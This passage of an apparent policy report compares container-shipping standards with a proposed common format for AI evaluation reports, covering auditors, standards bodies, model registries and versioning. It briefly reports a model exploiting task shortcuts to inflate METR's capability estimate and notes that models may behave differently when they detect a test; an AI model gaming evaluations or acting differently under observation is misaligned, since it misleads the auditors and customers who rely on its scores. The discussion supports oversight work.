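Customer trust seems to matter more to some developers than to others. The three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, while the seven companies in the middle averaged 36. All three sell mainly to businesses, and a business that puts a model into its own products has more reason than a casual user to ask where the data came from. The three may also score higher because they have less of a technical lead to protect than OpenAI or Anthropic.

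The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all had middling scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have no reason to aim for a high one. If so, a common format with a modest set of required fields could get them to fill in those fields and little else.

Smaller developers may have more reason than larger ones to adopt a common format. Jan Batzner, who co-leads Every Eval Ever, says in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that more metadata can help everyone, "especially small model providers". A little-known company with a good model needs customers to believe its scores, and reporting them in the same format as a famous rival would help. It also has less to lose from a common standard, like the European shipping lines that had few old containers to write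 off.

However, a format that only small developers adopted would miss most of what readers look up. Batzner and colleagues report that five companies produced 23 of the 24 AI systems that evaluators test most often.

### What auditors save, and what they could lose

A common format would save auditors a lot of dull work. If ten auditors each wrote a converter for each of the 31 formats in Every Eval Ever, they would write 310 converters. With a common format, they could share 31 converters and would need only ten more programs to read the output. An auditor could also compare a new model with models that others had tested.

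Despite the savings, a common form would limit outside assessments if it came to define what an auditor may see. The Frontier Model Forum lists three uses for these assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. A standard record of the developer's tests is most useful for the first. The other two require the auditor to do work that the developer did not do.

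In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. They want auditors to see training processes, internal records and staff as well as models, and to choose their own metrics instead of checking the developer's. They also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". If a common format limited what auditors could request, a developer could refuse a request because the form had no field for it.

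They do favour standardizing the audit report, including its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They propose four levels of assurance, with the higher levels relying less on the company's own statements. A common format could include this level as a field, so that readers would know whether the auditor had checked the figures or copied them from the developer.

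METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 illustrates what an auditor can find beyond the score. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A record with only the score and the main settings could have been complete and still contained the 13-hour estimate.

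Some auditors also keep information private. SecureBio has a set of test questions that it shares with no one, and it compares a model's results on these with its results on the other questions to detect leaks. It gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't train their models on particular tasks. A format that required every auditor to publish individual answers would ruin such tests. SecureBio does disclose the settings, the access it had and any effect of redactions on its conclusions, and it does not let developers redact unfavourable findings.

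Auditors still have to negotiate access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant it through individual contracts and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. After security incidents during external cyber tests, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Shared terms could stop a developer from shopping around for the most agreeable auditor, but terms that are too narrow would leave every auditor with the same poor access.

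Auditors also have a commercial worry. If a standard form makes one audit look much like another, developers can choose the cheapest auditor, as shipping lines could with Rotterdam's hauliers. An auditor that spends weeks reading transcripts would struggle to compete with one that only checks that the form is complete. Auditors therefore have good reason to support a common format for basic facts, as long as the format is a minimum and their contracts let them ask for more.

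### Which voluntary formats have spread?

If the two tables are roughly right, formats that rearrange public facts should spread more easily than formats that require new disclosures, and so far they mostly have.

Croissant is the best example of a common format succeeding in AI. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released it in 2024 as a format for describing datasets so that software can find and load them. The large dataset hosts Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate the descriptions automatically, and more than 400,000 datasets had one by the end of 2024. In 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began to require Croissant for new datasets submitted to its datasets track. Most dataset owners didn't have to do any work or disclose anything new, since the hosts generated the descriptions and the data was already public.

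MLPerf, which MLCommons also runs, measures how fast hardware can train or run standard models. It is harder to fit into the second table, because competing chip companies have used it to publish comparable results since 2018. One division requires everyone to run the same model, while another lets companies change it, and submitters review each other's entries before publication. Buyers of expensive chips want these figures, and rivals can learn little from them about how to design a chip. MLPerf shows that rivals will accept strict rules for comparison. But companies choose which tests to enter and can skip those they expect to lose, so it doesn't show that they will report their failures.

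The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting scheme for the Hiroshima Process, the G7's voluntary code for AI developers. In April 2025 it published the first 20 reports, with good uptake among the leading companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The form mostly asks for written answers on seven subjects, such as risk management and security. Companies can often draw these answers from policies they have already published, and two companies can answer the same question without giving any figures to compare.

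STREAM requires more specific facts, and no developer seems to have announced that it follows the checklist. This is weak evidence that developers don't use it, since a company could do so without mentioning it. The reports that Reed and colleagues graded can't show whether developers have adopted STREAM, because they came out before it did. McCaslin and colleagues intended STREAM for outside graders as well as developers, and so far only graders have visibly used it.

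Every Eval Ever has collected many results, but the leading developers have not clearly adopted it. Its database includes their models' results largely because other people contributed them. The 2026 paper has contributors from Meta, IBM and the AI company Writer, but none lists an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Batzner and colleagues offer co-authorship for significant contributions, which appeals to researchers but probably not to a company that wants to keep its test settings private. They acknowledge that the schema's value depends on broad adoption.

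Effort and secrecy each explain some of this record. Croissant spread where software generated the metadata, whereas STREAM needs a person to write the answers. The transparency index helps separate the two explanations. In 2024 its researchers asked companies to submit reports on 100 indicators, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of them. They had this information and were willing to publish it, but had not done so until asked. Requests do not always work, however. The next year, the researchers had to gather the information themselves for 6 of the 13 companies they scored, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

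### Who could raise the cost of staying out?

The US Navy wanted common container sizes but didn't much care which ones, and leasing companies needed a box that any carrier would rent. In AI, organizations with a similar interest in a common format could make partial disclosure less attractive. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage suggests candidates including government and company purchasing departments, investors, insurers, and authorities that control imports of advanced chips.

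Public buyers are the closest parallel to the Navy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for fields such as health and defence, and a government could require a common record in the same contract. The UK AI Security Institute already does something similar on a small scale. In its *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, it tells people who write tests for it to include an Inspect log as evidence that the test works. They use the institute's format because they want it to accept their work. A developer that does not sell to governments can ignore such a rule, and some frontier developers have hardly any outside customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc.

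Insurers are more like the leasing companies, because they deal with many firms and need to compare them. They also have a direct reason to treat a blank field as a bad sign, and can charge more for it, because they may have to pay for the damage if they misjudge a model. The head of Armilla AI, an insurance company that joined Appia, said shared criteria would let underwriters "price AI risk and stand behind it".

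It is too early to say whether insurers will have much influence. Some have moved to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow this. They also expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Brundage doubts that insurance against cyberattacks has been very successful.

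**Hosting platforms** could help spread a common format for model reports, as they did for Croissant. Hugging Face already hosts the Every Eval Ever database, and it could generate a record for each model or show a warning where one is missing. However, it has the most influence over models that people can download, and the strongest models are mostly available only through their developers' services and those of large cloud companies. A cloud company could require a standard record before offering another firm's model, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own models and might not want to set that precedent.

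**Regulators** can reach developers that have no customers, insurers or hosts to satisfy, and a fine can raise the cost of partial disclosure above the 1 shown in the table. But as Kolt and colleagues point out, a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from running rigorous tests. A regulator can respond by requiring particular tests as well as their results. It cannot easily require the unusual tests that a worried employee would think of, and developers may stop running those if they have to report every result.

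## Who could issue the format, register models and revise it?

Somebody has to write a common format before regulators, insurers and large buyers can demand it, and somebody has to keep track of the models it describes and update the format as tests change. With containers, TC 104 wrote and revised the size standard, and the BIC ran a register of owners. At least eight bodies have worked on standards or guidance for AI evaluation or transparency, but none combines legal weight, speed and the support of the leading developers.

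### Standards committees

SC 42, the AI committee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the closest equivalent to TC 104. It has 45 participating member countries and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* In November 2025 the committee published ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*. It defines the pieces of information people may need about an AI system and relates them to the aims of different readers. The taxonomy covers every kind of organisation and AI application, so it is much more general than a form for frontier models. A common format could borrow its definitions, but would also need units, required fields and a schema.

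The AI Standards Hub's project page *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* dates a draft of the standard to 15 February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ISO published the standard three years and nine months after the draft date. That is faster than the seven years TC 104 took to set container sizes, but slow for AI.

SC 42's work on testing is general too. ISO's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026) examines whether benchmarks could vary with a system's complexity and use. None of these documents is free, and 12792 costs 181 Swiss francs for 45 pages, which may deter a volunteer who wants to write a converter.

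Helping to write a standard takes much more effort than reading one. One of the 50 standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Each country has one vote, but some interviewees said that big technology companies place experts on several national committees and so can influence several votes. OpenAI and some other leading developers, however, have largely stayed away. A format from SC 42 might therefore reflect the views of large companies but lack the support of the developers whose models it describes.

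JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, can give a standard more legal weight. If a company follows a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the company meets the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method meets those requirements.

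iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) dates the European edition of the transparency taxonomy to 18 November 2025, the same month as ISO's. JTC 21 can evidently move fast when SC 42 has done the drafting. But adoption by JTC 21 does not create the presumption until the Commission cites the standard. Roberts and Ziosi also note that some ISO/IEC standards proved inadequate for the Act's purposes, so a European format could end up different from the international one.

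### Government institutes

CAISI, the AI standards centre at NIST, publishes its documents for free and can produce a draft in months. Besides its draft on benchmark tests, it helped write NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. ISED points evaluators to a CAISI report template. NIST also prepares "zero drafts", preliminary texts on which it collects public comments before a standards committee starts work. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* is an outline for one of these drafts.

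NIST now lists the centre on its website as CAISSI, with "SI" standing for super intelligence. NIST says the centre's tasks include working towards "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". That would make other governments wary of a format the centre controlled. The container sizes also came from an American committee, but other countries could bargain over them in TC 104, whereas they have no vote on a NIST document.

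The international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has a broader membership of nine countries and the EU. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 to identify best practices (NIST, 2026) and finished their first guide seven months later. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to keep the full log of each run, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. An evaluator who did this would have most of the facts for a common record, but not in a common layout.

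The guide is voluntary, and the network does not include China, where developers such as Z.ai are based. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will pay particular attention to agents in their next round of work.

### Industry and research groups

The Frontier Model Forum speaks for large developers. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member firms use outside assessors. In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum recommended that NIST's testing standard draw on the Forum's reports. The advice is reasonable, since these firms have a lot of experience with testing, but following it would give them a large say in how others judge their models.

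MLCommons, the consortium behind Croissant and MLPerf, has a closer connection to ISO. According to MLCommons, two ISO/IEC standards cite its benchmarks as examples, and it is contributing to a third, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on what makes a benchmark useful. MLCommons also has the best record of getting people to use a format, since Croissant is already used for hundreds of thousands of datasets.

The EvalEval Coalition is the most open of the candidates and the only one with a working schema for evaluation results. Anyone can propose a change to the schema, Every Eval Ever. According to Batzner and colleagues, volunteers discuss each substantial proposal, and the maintainers then try to reach consensus. If they cannot, they decide by majority and record the dissenting views. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* shows contributors how to make a score appear on a model's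 Hugging Face page, with a link to the full record. The coalition's main weakness is that no leading developer has committed to using the schema.

Independent evaluators have formed their own group. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, which announced the group's launch in San Diego, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. The forum could represent auditors well, but developers would distrust a format written only by auditors, just as auditors would distrust one written only by developers.

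| Body | Who decides | Pace so far | Openness | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National delegations | Almost four years for 12792 | Entry through national bodies; paid documents | None unless a law or contract cites it |
| JTC 21 | European national bodies | Same month as ISO for 12792 | Entry through national bodies; paid documents | Can support a presumption of compliance in the EU |
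| CAISI, now CAISSI | US government | Months per draft | Free drafts, public comment | Voluntary |
| NAAIMES | Nine governments and the EU | Seven months for its first guide | Free guide; members agree the text | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large developers | Four technical reports by September 2025 | Free reports on members' practice | Voluntary |
| MLCommons | Companies and researchers | Croissant in wide use within a year | Free formats | Voluntary, though ISO/IEC standards cite its benchmarks |
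| EvalEval Coalition | Maintainers of the schema | Launched in February 2026 | Anyone can propose a change | Voluntary |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Independent evaluators | Promised a standard at its launch | Network of evaluation organisations | Voluntary |

### Is it too soon for a standard?

Roberts and Ziosi doubt that ISO should try to standardize the frontier of AI. They argue that a manufacturer can build and test a shipping container from a document that sets out its dimensions and required performance, but a standard for testing AI models would also need a more detailed layer covering the latest test methods. ISO's committees usually take 18, 24 or 36 months per standard, which is too slow for writing that layer. Roberts and Ziosi would limit SC 42 to well-established, "trailing-edge" matters and leave the "leading edge" to quicker organizations such as industry consortia and government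 institutes.

They don't want those organisations to replace ISO, although ISO lost to a newer body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, when it tried to write Internet standards in the 1980s. But companies adopted common Internet standards without outside pressure because their computers needed them to communicate. AI developers have less reason to adopt standards on safety or fairness, so ISO's links with governments and certification schemes are more useful for AI than they were for the Internet.

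The interviews focused on fairness in language models, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that this case represents every AI standard. Fairness is especially hard for an international committee to standardise. One American guideline treats a selection process as suspect if it accepts members of a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. An interviewee said that deploying a system under this rule would be illegal in Britain. Delegates can agree on how to record a model's version or temperature without resolving that kind of disagreement, so Roberts and Ziosi's doubts apply less to a reporting format than to a standard for how a model should behave.

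There are also good reasons to start early. If an evaluator doesn't record the temperature today, nobody may be able to recover it in two years, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then, which would rule out a new test. Waiting also increases the number of formats to convert later, whereas the European shipping lines had few old containers to replace. Roberts and Ziosi found that potential users of AI standards already felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents. More competing documents would also make it easier for a company to pick the least demanding one.

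Containers also provide the strongest argument against setting a standard early. TC 104 fixed the width before pallets mattered to most carriers, and European hauliers spent decades working around it. ISED is similarly concerned that an overly rigid approach to AI reports could encourage gaming or hold back innovation. But adding a field to a schema is far easier than adding six centimetres to every container, so for basic facts about a test, an early standard that is easy to change seems better than a late one.

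ISO can approve a specification written by a faster organisation. Under its procedure for Publicly Available Specifications, an outside organisation writes the specification and submits it to ISO and the IEC for approval. EvalEval or MLCommons could write the format, for example, and SC 42 could approve its most stable part. Roberts and Ziosi caution that this route is still slow compared with the pace of AI development, and that the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to push through a text that suits them.

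### How the BIC identifies a container

The Bureau International des Containers (BIC) began its register of owners outside ISO in much the same way. It developed a system of container codes in 1970, two years after ISO published its container sizes. According to the BIC, ISO adopted the system in 1972 and gave the BIC the exclusive right to allocate the codes for international transport. The system is now part of ISO 6346, the standard for marking containers.

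In the container number CSQU3054383, the letters CSQ identify the owner, and U means that it is a freight container. (J is for detachable equipment and Z for trailers and chassis.) The owner chose the serial number 305438, and the final 3 is a check digit calculated from the other ten characters.

The check digit calculation numbers the letters in order from 10 for A to 38 for Z, skipping 11, 22 and 33 because they are multiples of 11. It then multiplies each character's value by a weight that doubles from one position to the next.

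| | C | S | Q | U | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 13 | 30 | 28 | 32 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Product | 13 | 60 | 112 | 256 | 48 | 0 | 320 | 512 | 768 | 4,096 |

The products add up to 6,185. Dividing by 11 gives 562 with a remainder of 3, so the check digit is 3. (If the remainder is 10, the check digit is 0.)

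If a clerk types 306438 instead of 305438, the sum rises by 64 to 6,249, which leaves a remainder of 1. The terminal's software then rejects the number because its check digit is 3, not 1. BIC's *Container Check Digit Calculator* explains that the digit also catches mistakes by cameras that read container numbers.

The check digit does not catch every error. If the clerk types M instead of C, the first value changes from 13 to 24. The sum rises by 11, so the remainder is still 3 and MSQU3054383 passes. A search of the register would show that the code MSQ belongs to someone else or is not registered. Neither check reveals what is in the container, and anyone can make up a serial number and calculate the right check digit for it.

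The BIC's central register stays small because it lists owners, not individual containers. Three letters allow 17,576 owner codes, and each owner can number up to a million containers under one code. BIC's *The international register of container owner codes* notes that the owner can use the number to look up a container's dimensions, age and maintenance in its own database.

Customs officers give the register much of its force. They can check whether an operator has a code, and the BIC's *Registration Procedure* (2025) warns that they may stop containers with an unregistered or misused one. The BIC removes a code at the owner's request or on the instructions of an arbitration court, and the online register is updated monthly, according to the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping's *Registration of a container owner code (a BIC Code)*.

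### One model, several names

AI models have no equivalent of the BIC code. Batzner and colleagues ask contributors to identify each model by its developer and model name, but developers' naming is inconsistent. Some names include a date, as in "claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219", while others, such as "gemini-2.5-pro", do not. The software that ran a test may also add the name of a hosting service, as in "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini". Leaderboards often use informal names.

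A common spelling for model names would solve only part of the problem, because a developer can release a new version of a model under the same name. Hosting services can also alter a model, whereas a container stays the same whichever ship carries it. NAAIMES warns that these services may store a model's parameters less precisely or limit how much text it can process at once.

A registry therefore needs several kinds of identifier:

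| What it identifies | Who assigns it | When a new one is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or evaluator | Central registrar | A new organisation joins |
| Model version | Developer | Any parameter changes |
| Hosted configuration | Hosting service | The precision, text limit or safeguards change |
| Test version | Whoever maintains the test | The questions or scoring change |
| Test run | Evaluator's software | Every run |

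The registrar would do little more than the BIC does. It would give each organisation a short code and keep a dated list of the names used for each model version. It should also record any parent model and keep withdrawn models on the list, because old results still refer to them. Evaluators need codes too, since they also change their names, as CAISI and the international network have done.

Test runs don't need a registrar. Every Eval Ever gives each run a standard type of random identifier with about 5 × 10^36 possible values, so evaluators can generate identifiers on their own computers with almost no chance that two will ever match.

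A cryptographic hash could check model versions more strictly than a check digit checks container numbers. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The developer of Larch-2, the invented model, could register a hash of the model's parameters without revealing them. An auditor with access to the files could then confirm which version it had tested. A customer using Larch-2 over the internet could not confirm the version and would have to trust the developer to run the registered one.

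Hugging Face would be the easiest choice of registrar, because its naming style is already common and it hosts many of the models. But it has its own commercial interests, and developers that don't publish their parameters need it less. The EU's AI Office has more authority, and the AI Act already requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. But that list leaves out most of the models that researchers test, and American or Chinese developers may not want a European regulator to name their products.

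A small independent registrar funded by fees, like the BIC, would probably be more acceptable to rivals. EvalEval could start one, since its software already matches different names for the same model, and ISO could appoint the registrar later. Someone would still have to enforce registration, as customs officers do for containers. A regulator could do this by refusing any report without a registered identifier.

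### Changing the format without breaking old records

Some AI tests are useful for less time than ISO takes to write a standard. For example, by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness, so that version of the test had almost nothing left to measure. NAAIMES calls a test "saturated" when it no longer distinguishes between the best models. Tests saturate at different speeds. Batzner and colleagues compared the difficulty of individual questions and suggest that GPQA, a science test, may go quickly from hard to saturated, while a word-game test with more varied questions will probably stay useful for longer.

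Like TC 104's performance standard for containers, a format that specified how to describe any test could stay the same as tests changed, while one that listed the tests every developer must run would need constant revision. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives organisations a four-stage method for designing an assessment around their own aims, rather than a fixed list of tests.

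The drawback is that developers could describe easy tests perfectly and skip the hard ones. Somebody therefore has to choose the tests, and this could be a regulator rather than the body that maintains the format. The regulator could publish a list of required tests and change it every few months, and the results would still fit the same records.

Even a format that leaves out the choice of tests will need new fields, because models gain features that the format's designers did not foresee. Every Eval Ever handles this with a small required core and open-ended sections called "additional_details". Drupal, a project that makes website software, uses these sections for its own tests of AI tools. Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking* explains that the developers first planned a separate block for Drupal's data, but the schema doesn't allow unknown fields at the top level. They put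 the data in the open-ended sections instead, so ordinary Every Eval Ever software can still read the rest of the record.

Extensions can also bring back the original problem. If one evaluator records "reasoning effort" and another records the same setting as "thinking level", software will treat them as different fields. The maintainers need to watch for fields that many people have added and give each field one name and definition in the shared schema.

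Readers can use version numbers to see which definitions apply. NAAIMES recommends semantic versioning for tests. In a version number such as 2.1.3, the first part changes with a significant redesign, the second with an addition or adjustment, and the third with a bug fix. Readers should still compare only scores from exactly the same version, because fixing a bug in the scoring code can change a result as much as adding questions.

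The same system suits the format itself. The following changes might arise for a record of Larch-2:

| Change | Effect on old records | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Add an optional field for a new memory feature | Still valid | Change the second number |
| Rename "maximum output" | Software can convert them | Change the first number and supply a converter |
| Make "maximum output" compulsory | Some would fail the new check | Change the first number; judge old records by the old rules |
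| Measure output in characters instead of tokens | The same figure would mean something else | Add a new field and leave the old one alone |
| Replace half the questions in a test | No effect on the format | Give the test a new version number |

Redefining an existing field would be more disruptive than adding an optional one, much as introducing the 49-foot container, which too much existing equipment could not handle, was more disruptive than making containers taller. Old software might even accept the redefined field without warning and produce a wrong result.

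Every Eval Ever already follows some of these rules. Each record includes its schema version and stays valid under that version. Batzner and colleagues provide conversion tools where they can. Under their proposal for disputes, if a developer complains that a leaderboard tested its agent with an outdated harness, the maintainers would keep the result, mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new one. The maintainers would not decide which result was right.

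Revising the format becomes riskier once a law refers to it. If the law cites a particular version, developers may have to keep filling in fields that nobody uses any more. If it cites whatever version is latest, a few maintainers could change companies' legal duties by editing the format. A legislature could reduce both risks by citing only the small core, which should rarely change, and leaving the extensions voluntary.

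## Where does the container analogy fail?

With a registry and a well-kept format, readers could tell which model a report describes and what each field means, but not whether the entries are true. This is the most serious of several differences between a container and an AI report.

### A false report fits the format

If a manufacturer builds a container too wide, the mistake becomes obvious when a crane can't lower it between the guides in a ship's hold. Nobody has to inspect the container or trust its owner. The owner also has good reason to get the size right even when nobody is checking, because a container that doesn't fit stays on the quay.

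Suppose instead that the developer of Larch-2, the invented model, falsely raises its score on the 200 algebra questions from 71% to 81%, and changes the number of correct answers from 142 to 162 and the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.8 to match. The software accepts the record because its numbers are consistent. The format's checks, like the check digit on a container number, can catch accidental errors but not deliberate falsification. The false score harms customers, who may take months to notice that the model is worse than they expected and may then blame their own instructions.

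A reporting format does at least make a false claim specific enough to test. Nobody can test the sentence "Larch-2 is excellent at algebra", but an auditor can rerun a named version of a test under stated settings and see whether the model gets about 162 answers right, a score of about 71%. A gap of 10 points would be more than twice the standard error of the difference (about 4.3 points). That would justify asking for the developer's logs, though it would not prove fraud. It would also be easier to prove in court that a figure in a defined field is false than to prove that a vague boast is.

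This only helps if somebody reruns the test, and most public results lack the settings an auditor would need. It helps even less with training, since no auditor will spend hundreds of millions of dollars repeating a training run to check one number.

### A container works whatever is inside

Container size standards work regardless of what is inside the container, but an AI report is valuable only for its contents. A crane driver can lift a container without knowing whether it holds shoes or engine parts. Someone choosing between models can't use the result of a test that every model passes, even if it is correctly formatted.

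Wide adoption would be weaker evidence that a standard works for AI reports than it was for containers. Even if every developer used a common format, readers would still have to examine what each one had written.

The contrast between containers and records is only partial, because software can sort records whatever they contain, and some shipping work depends on what is in the container. A crane driver can ignore the contents, but a ship's officers need to know how much each container weighs and whether its cargo might catch fire. The size standard doesn't cover either.

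### Length and ability

Two people with tape measures will agree on a container's length to within a few millimetres, and nobody doubts that they have measured length. People can also agree on the score of an AI test but still disagree about what it measures. A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests of language models. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, narrowed them down by keyword and with the help of a language model, and had 29 experts assess the rest. The experts looked at the ability each test was meant to measure, the task it set and the way it scored answers. For example, GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It sets school word problems and counts an answer as correct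 if it exactly matches the right number. If the ability is poorly defined, or the task or scoring is a poor measure of it, even an accurate score can be misleading.

| What the article did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
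| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions contested, including those of "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the tests (0.782 × 0.522) had a definition that most people in the field would accept.

The choice of questions can also make a score misleading. AIME, a mathematics exam that evaluators often give to models, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Even if a developer reported every setting along with its AIME score, a customer who needed a model for engineering calculations could still make a bad choice.

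The 53.4% is probably too high, because the reviewers accepted fairly light evidence, such as an argument that a test better captured what users wanted. A test can still be valid, though, even if its designers never showed that it was. Two reviewers assessing the same article agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The articles also come from academic conferences from 2018 to 2024, and developers may take more care over the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

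Validity is at least something that researchers can study with data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from a simple model used in the social sciences:

score on test *i* = λᵢ × ability + errorᵢ

Here λᵢ is the strength of the link between the test and the ability. If scores and ability are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests of the same ability should be the product of their links. Two algebra tests with links of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at only 0.2, at least one of them is probably measuring something else. Both should also correlate less with a test of, say, legal knowledge than with each other. Otherwise they may only be measuring a model's general ability.

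A common format would make such studies easier, because they need results for many models on many tests, obtained under known conditions. But a high correlation can't show what two tests have in common. Both might measure reasoning, or the questions from both might have leaked into the same training data.

Developers also tend to optimise for a measure once it is published. A model that detects a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, whereas a container's width is the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Auditors can limit the problem by keeping some test questions private and replacing them often.

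### A few firms that need not trade with one another

A container passes between shipping lines, ports, railways and hauliers, many of which have never dealt with its owner. Any of them can refuse a box that is damaged or the wrong size. In effect, people with their own money at stake are constantly inspecting containers, so the standard doesn't need a separate body to enforce it.

AI developers seldom hand models to one another as shipping carriers do with containers. OpenAI can do business without accepting a report from Anthropic, and both have reasons to keep their training methods secret. Five companies produced nearly all of the systems that evaluators test most often, so if even one or two refused to report, the record would have a large gap.

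The small number of AI firms is also an advantage. A government could place a team of inspectors in each of five companies, but could never place one everywhere containers are packed. But a small group of companies can also choose which auditors to let in. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the auditor METR acknowledges its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

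### The safety plate

Despite these differences, shipping's rules on a container's strength, weight and cargo are a close parallel to AI reports. In both, a false statement can fit the required format perfectly.

A container that meets the size standard can still collapse under the containers stacked on it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began to study container safety in 1967, a year before ISO published its sizes. This led to the International Convention for Safe Containers, which a conference adopted in December 1972 and which took effect in September 1977. According to IMO's *International Convention for Safe Containers (CSC)*, a government, or an organisation acting for it, approves containers under common strength tests and authorises the manufacturer to attach a safety approval plate. Other countries in the convention should then accept the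 plate without testing the container again.

According to BIC, the plate must be at least 20 centimetres wide and 10 high, with permanent lettering. It lists the country of approval, the date of manufacture, an identification number, the container's maximum loaded weight and the load that may be stacked on top. The owner must have the container examined periodically.

The convention has needed some tightening, partly because even the metal plates it required could mislead. IMO's *1972 Convention for Safe Containers (CSC 1972)* lists amendments that gave owners until January 1985 to put plates on older containers and, in 1991, rules to stop people marking containers with misleading maximum weights.

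AI reporting could use a similar system of mutual acceptance. If one government approved an auditor's methods, others could accept the auditor's results, and the developer wouldn't have to repeat the same tests. But a safety plate only certifies what a container can carry and doesn't show what is in it today.

### Weighing the box

The people who plan where each container goes on a ship need its actual weight. If they put a heavy container near the top of a stack because its declared weight is too low, the stack may collapse or fall overboard.

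The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, the main treaty on ship safety, had always required a container's gross mass to be declared, as Maritime Professional's *SOLAS Container Weight Requirements FAQ* notes. It did not require anyone to verify the figure. After false weights contributed to accidents, the IMO started work on new rules in 2011 and adopted them in November 2014. They took effect on 1 July 2016, more than 48 years after ISO published the container's dimensions.

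IMO's *Verification of the gross mass of a packed container* describes two permitted methods:

1. **Weigh the packed container.**
2. **Weigh everything that goes into it**, including pallets and packing material, and add the weight of the empty box. The country where the shipper packs the container must have approved the method.

For example, a shipper using the second method might add 18,000 kilograms for the cargo, 700 for pallets and packing material and 2,300 for the empty container, and declare 21,000 kilograms. The shipper is responsible for the figure and must send it to the ship and the terminal early enough for them to plan the loading. A container without a verified weight cannot go on the ship, although the terminal can agree to weigh it on the shipper's behalf. The ship's master may refuse a container even if its papers are in order.

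The rule made a missing weight as obvious as a missing corner fitting, because either one stops the container at the quay. A false weight is harder to detect. The first method uses a reading from certified equipment, but the second relies on the shipper's own addition, so a shipper that leaves out a pallet will still have a valid form.

### What inspectors find

Weighing a container doesn't show whether it holds charcoal or furniture, so dangerous cargo needs another kind of check. Shippers have to declare it and pack it properly, but some have a reason not to declare it, since dangerous goods often cost more to send and some shipping lines refuse them. Governments may open containers in their ports to see whether the contents match the papers.

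According to the World Shipping Council, which represents the shipping lines, 8.64% of inspected shipments had deficiencies in 2017, 6.54% in 2019 and 11.39% in 2024. The council took over the series after the IMO stopped publishing it. *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies* (Schuler, 2026) reports a rate above 10% for 2025 as well. The newest report covers more than 93,000 inspections in seven countries, according to The Maritime Executive's *High Rate of Safety Deficiencies Found in Cargo Inspection Reports*.

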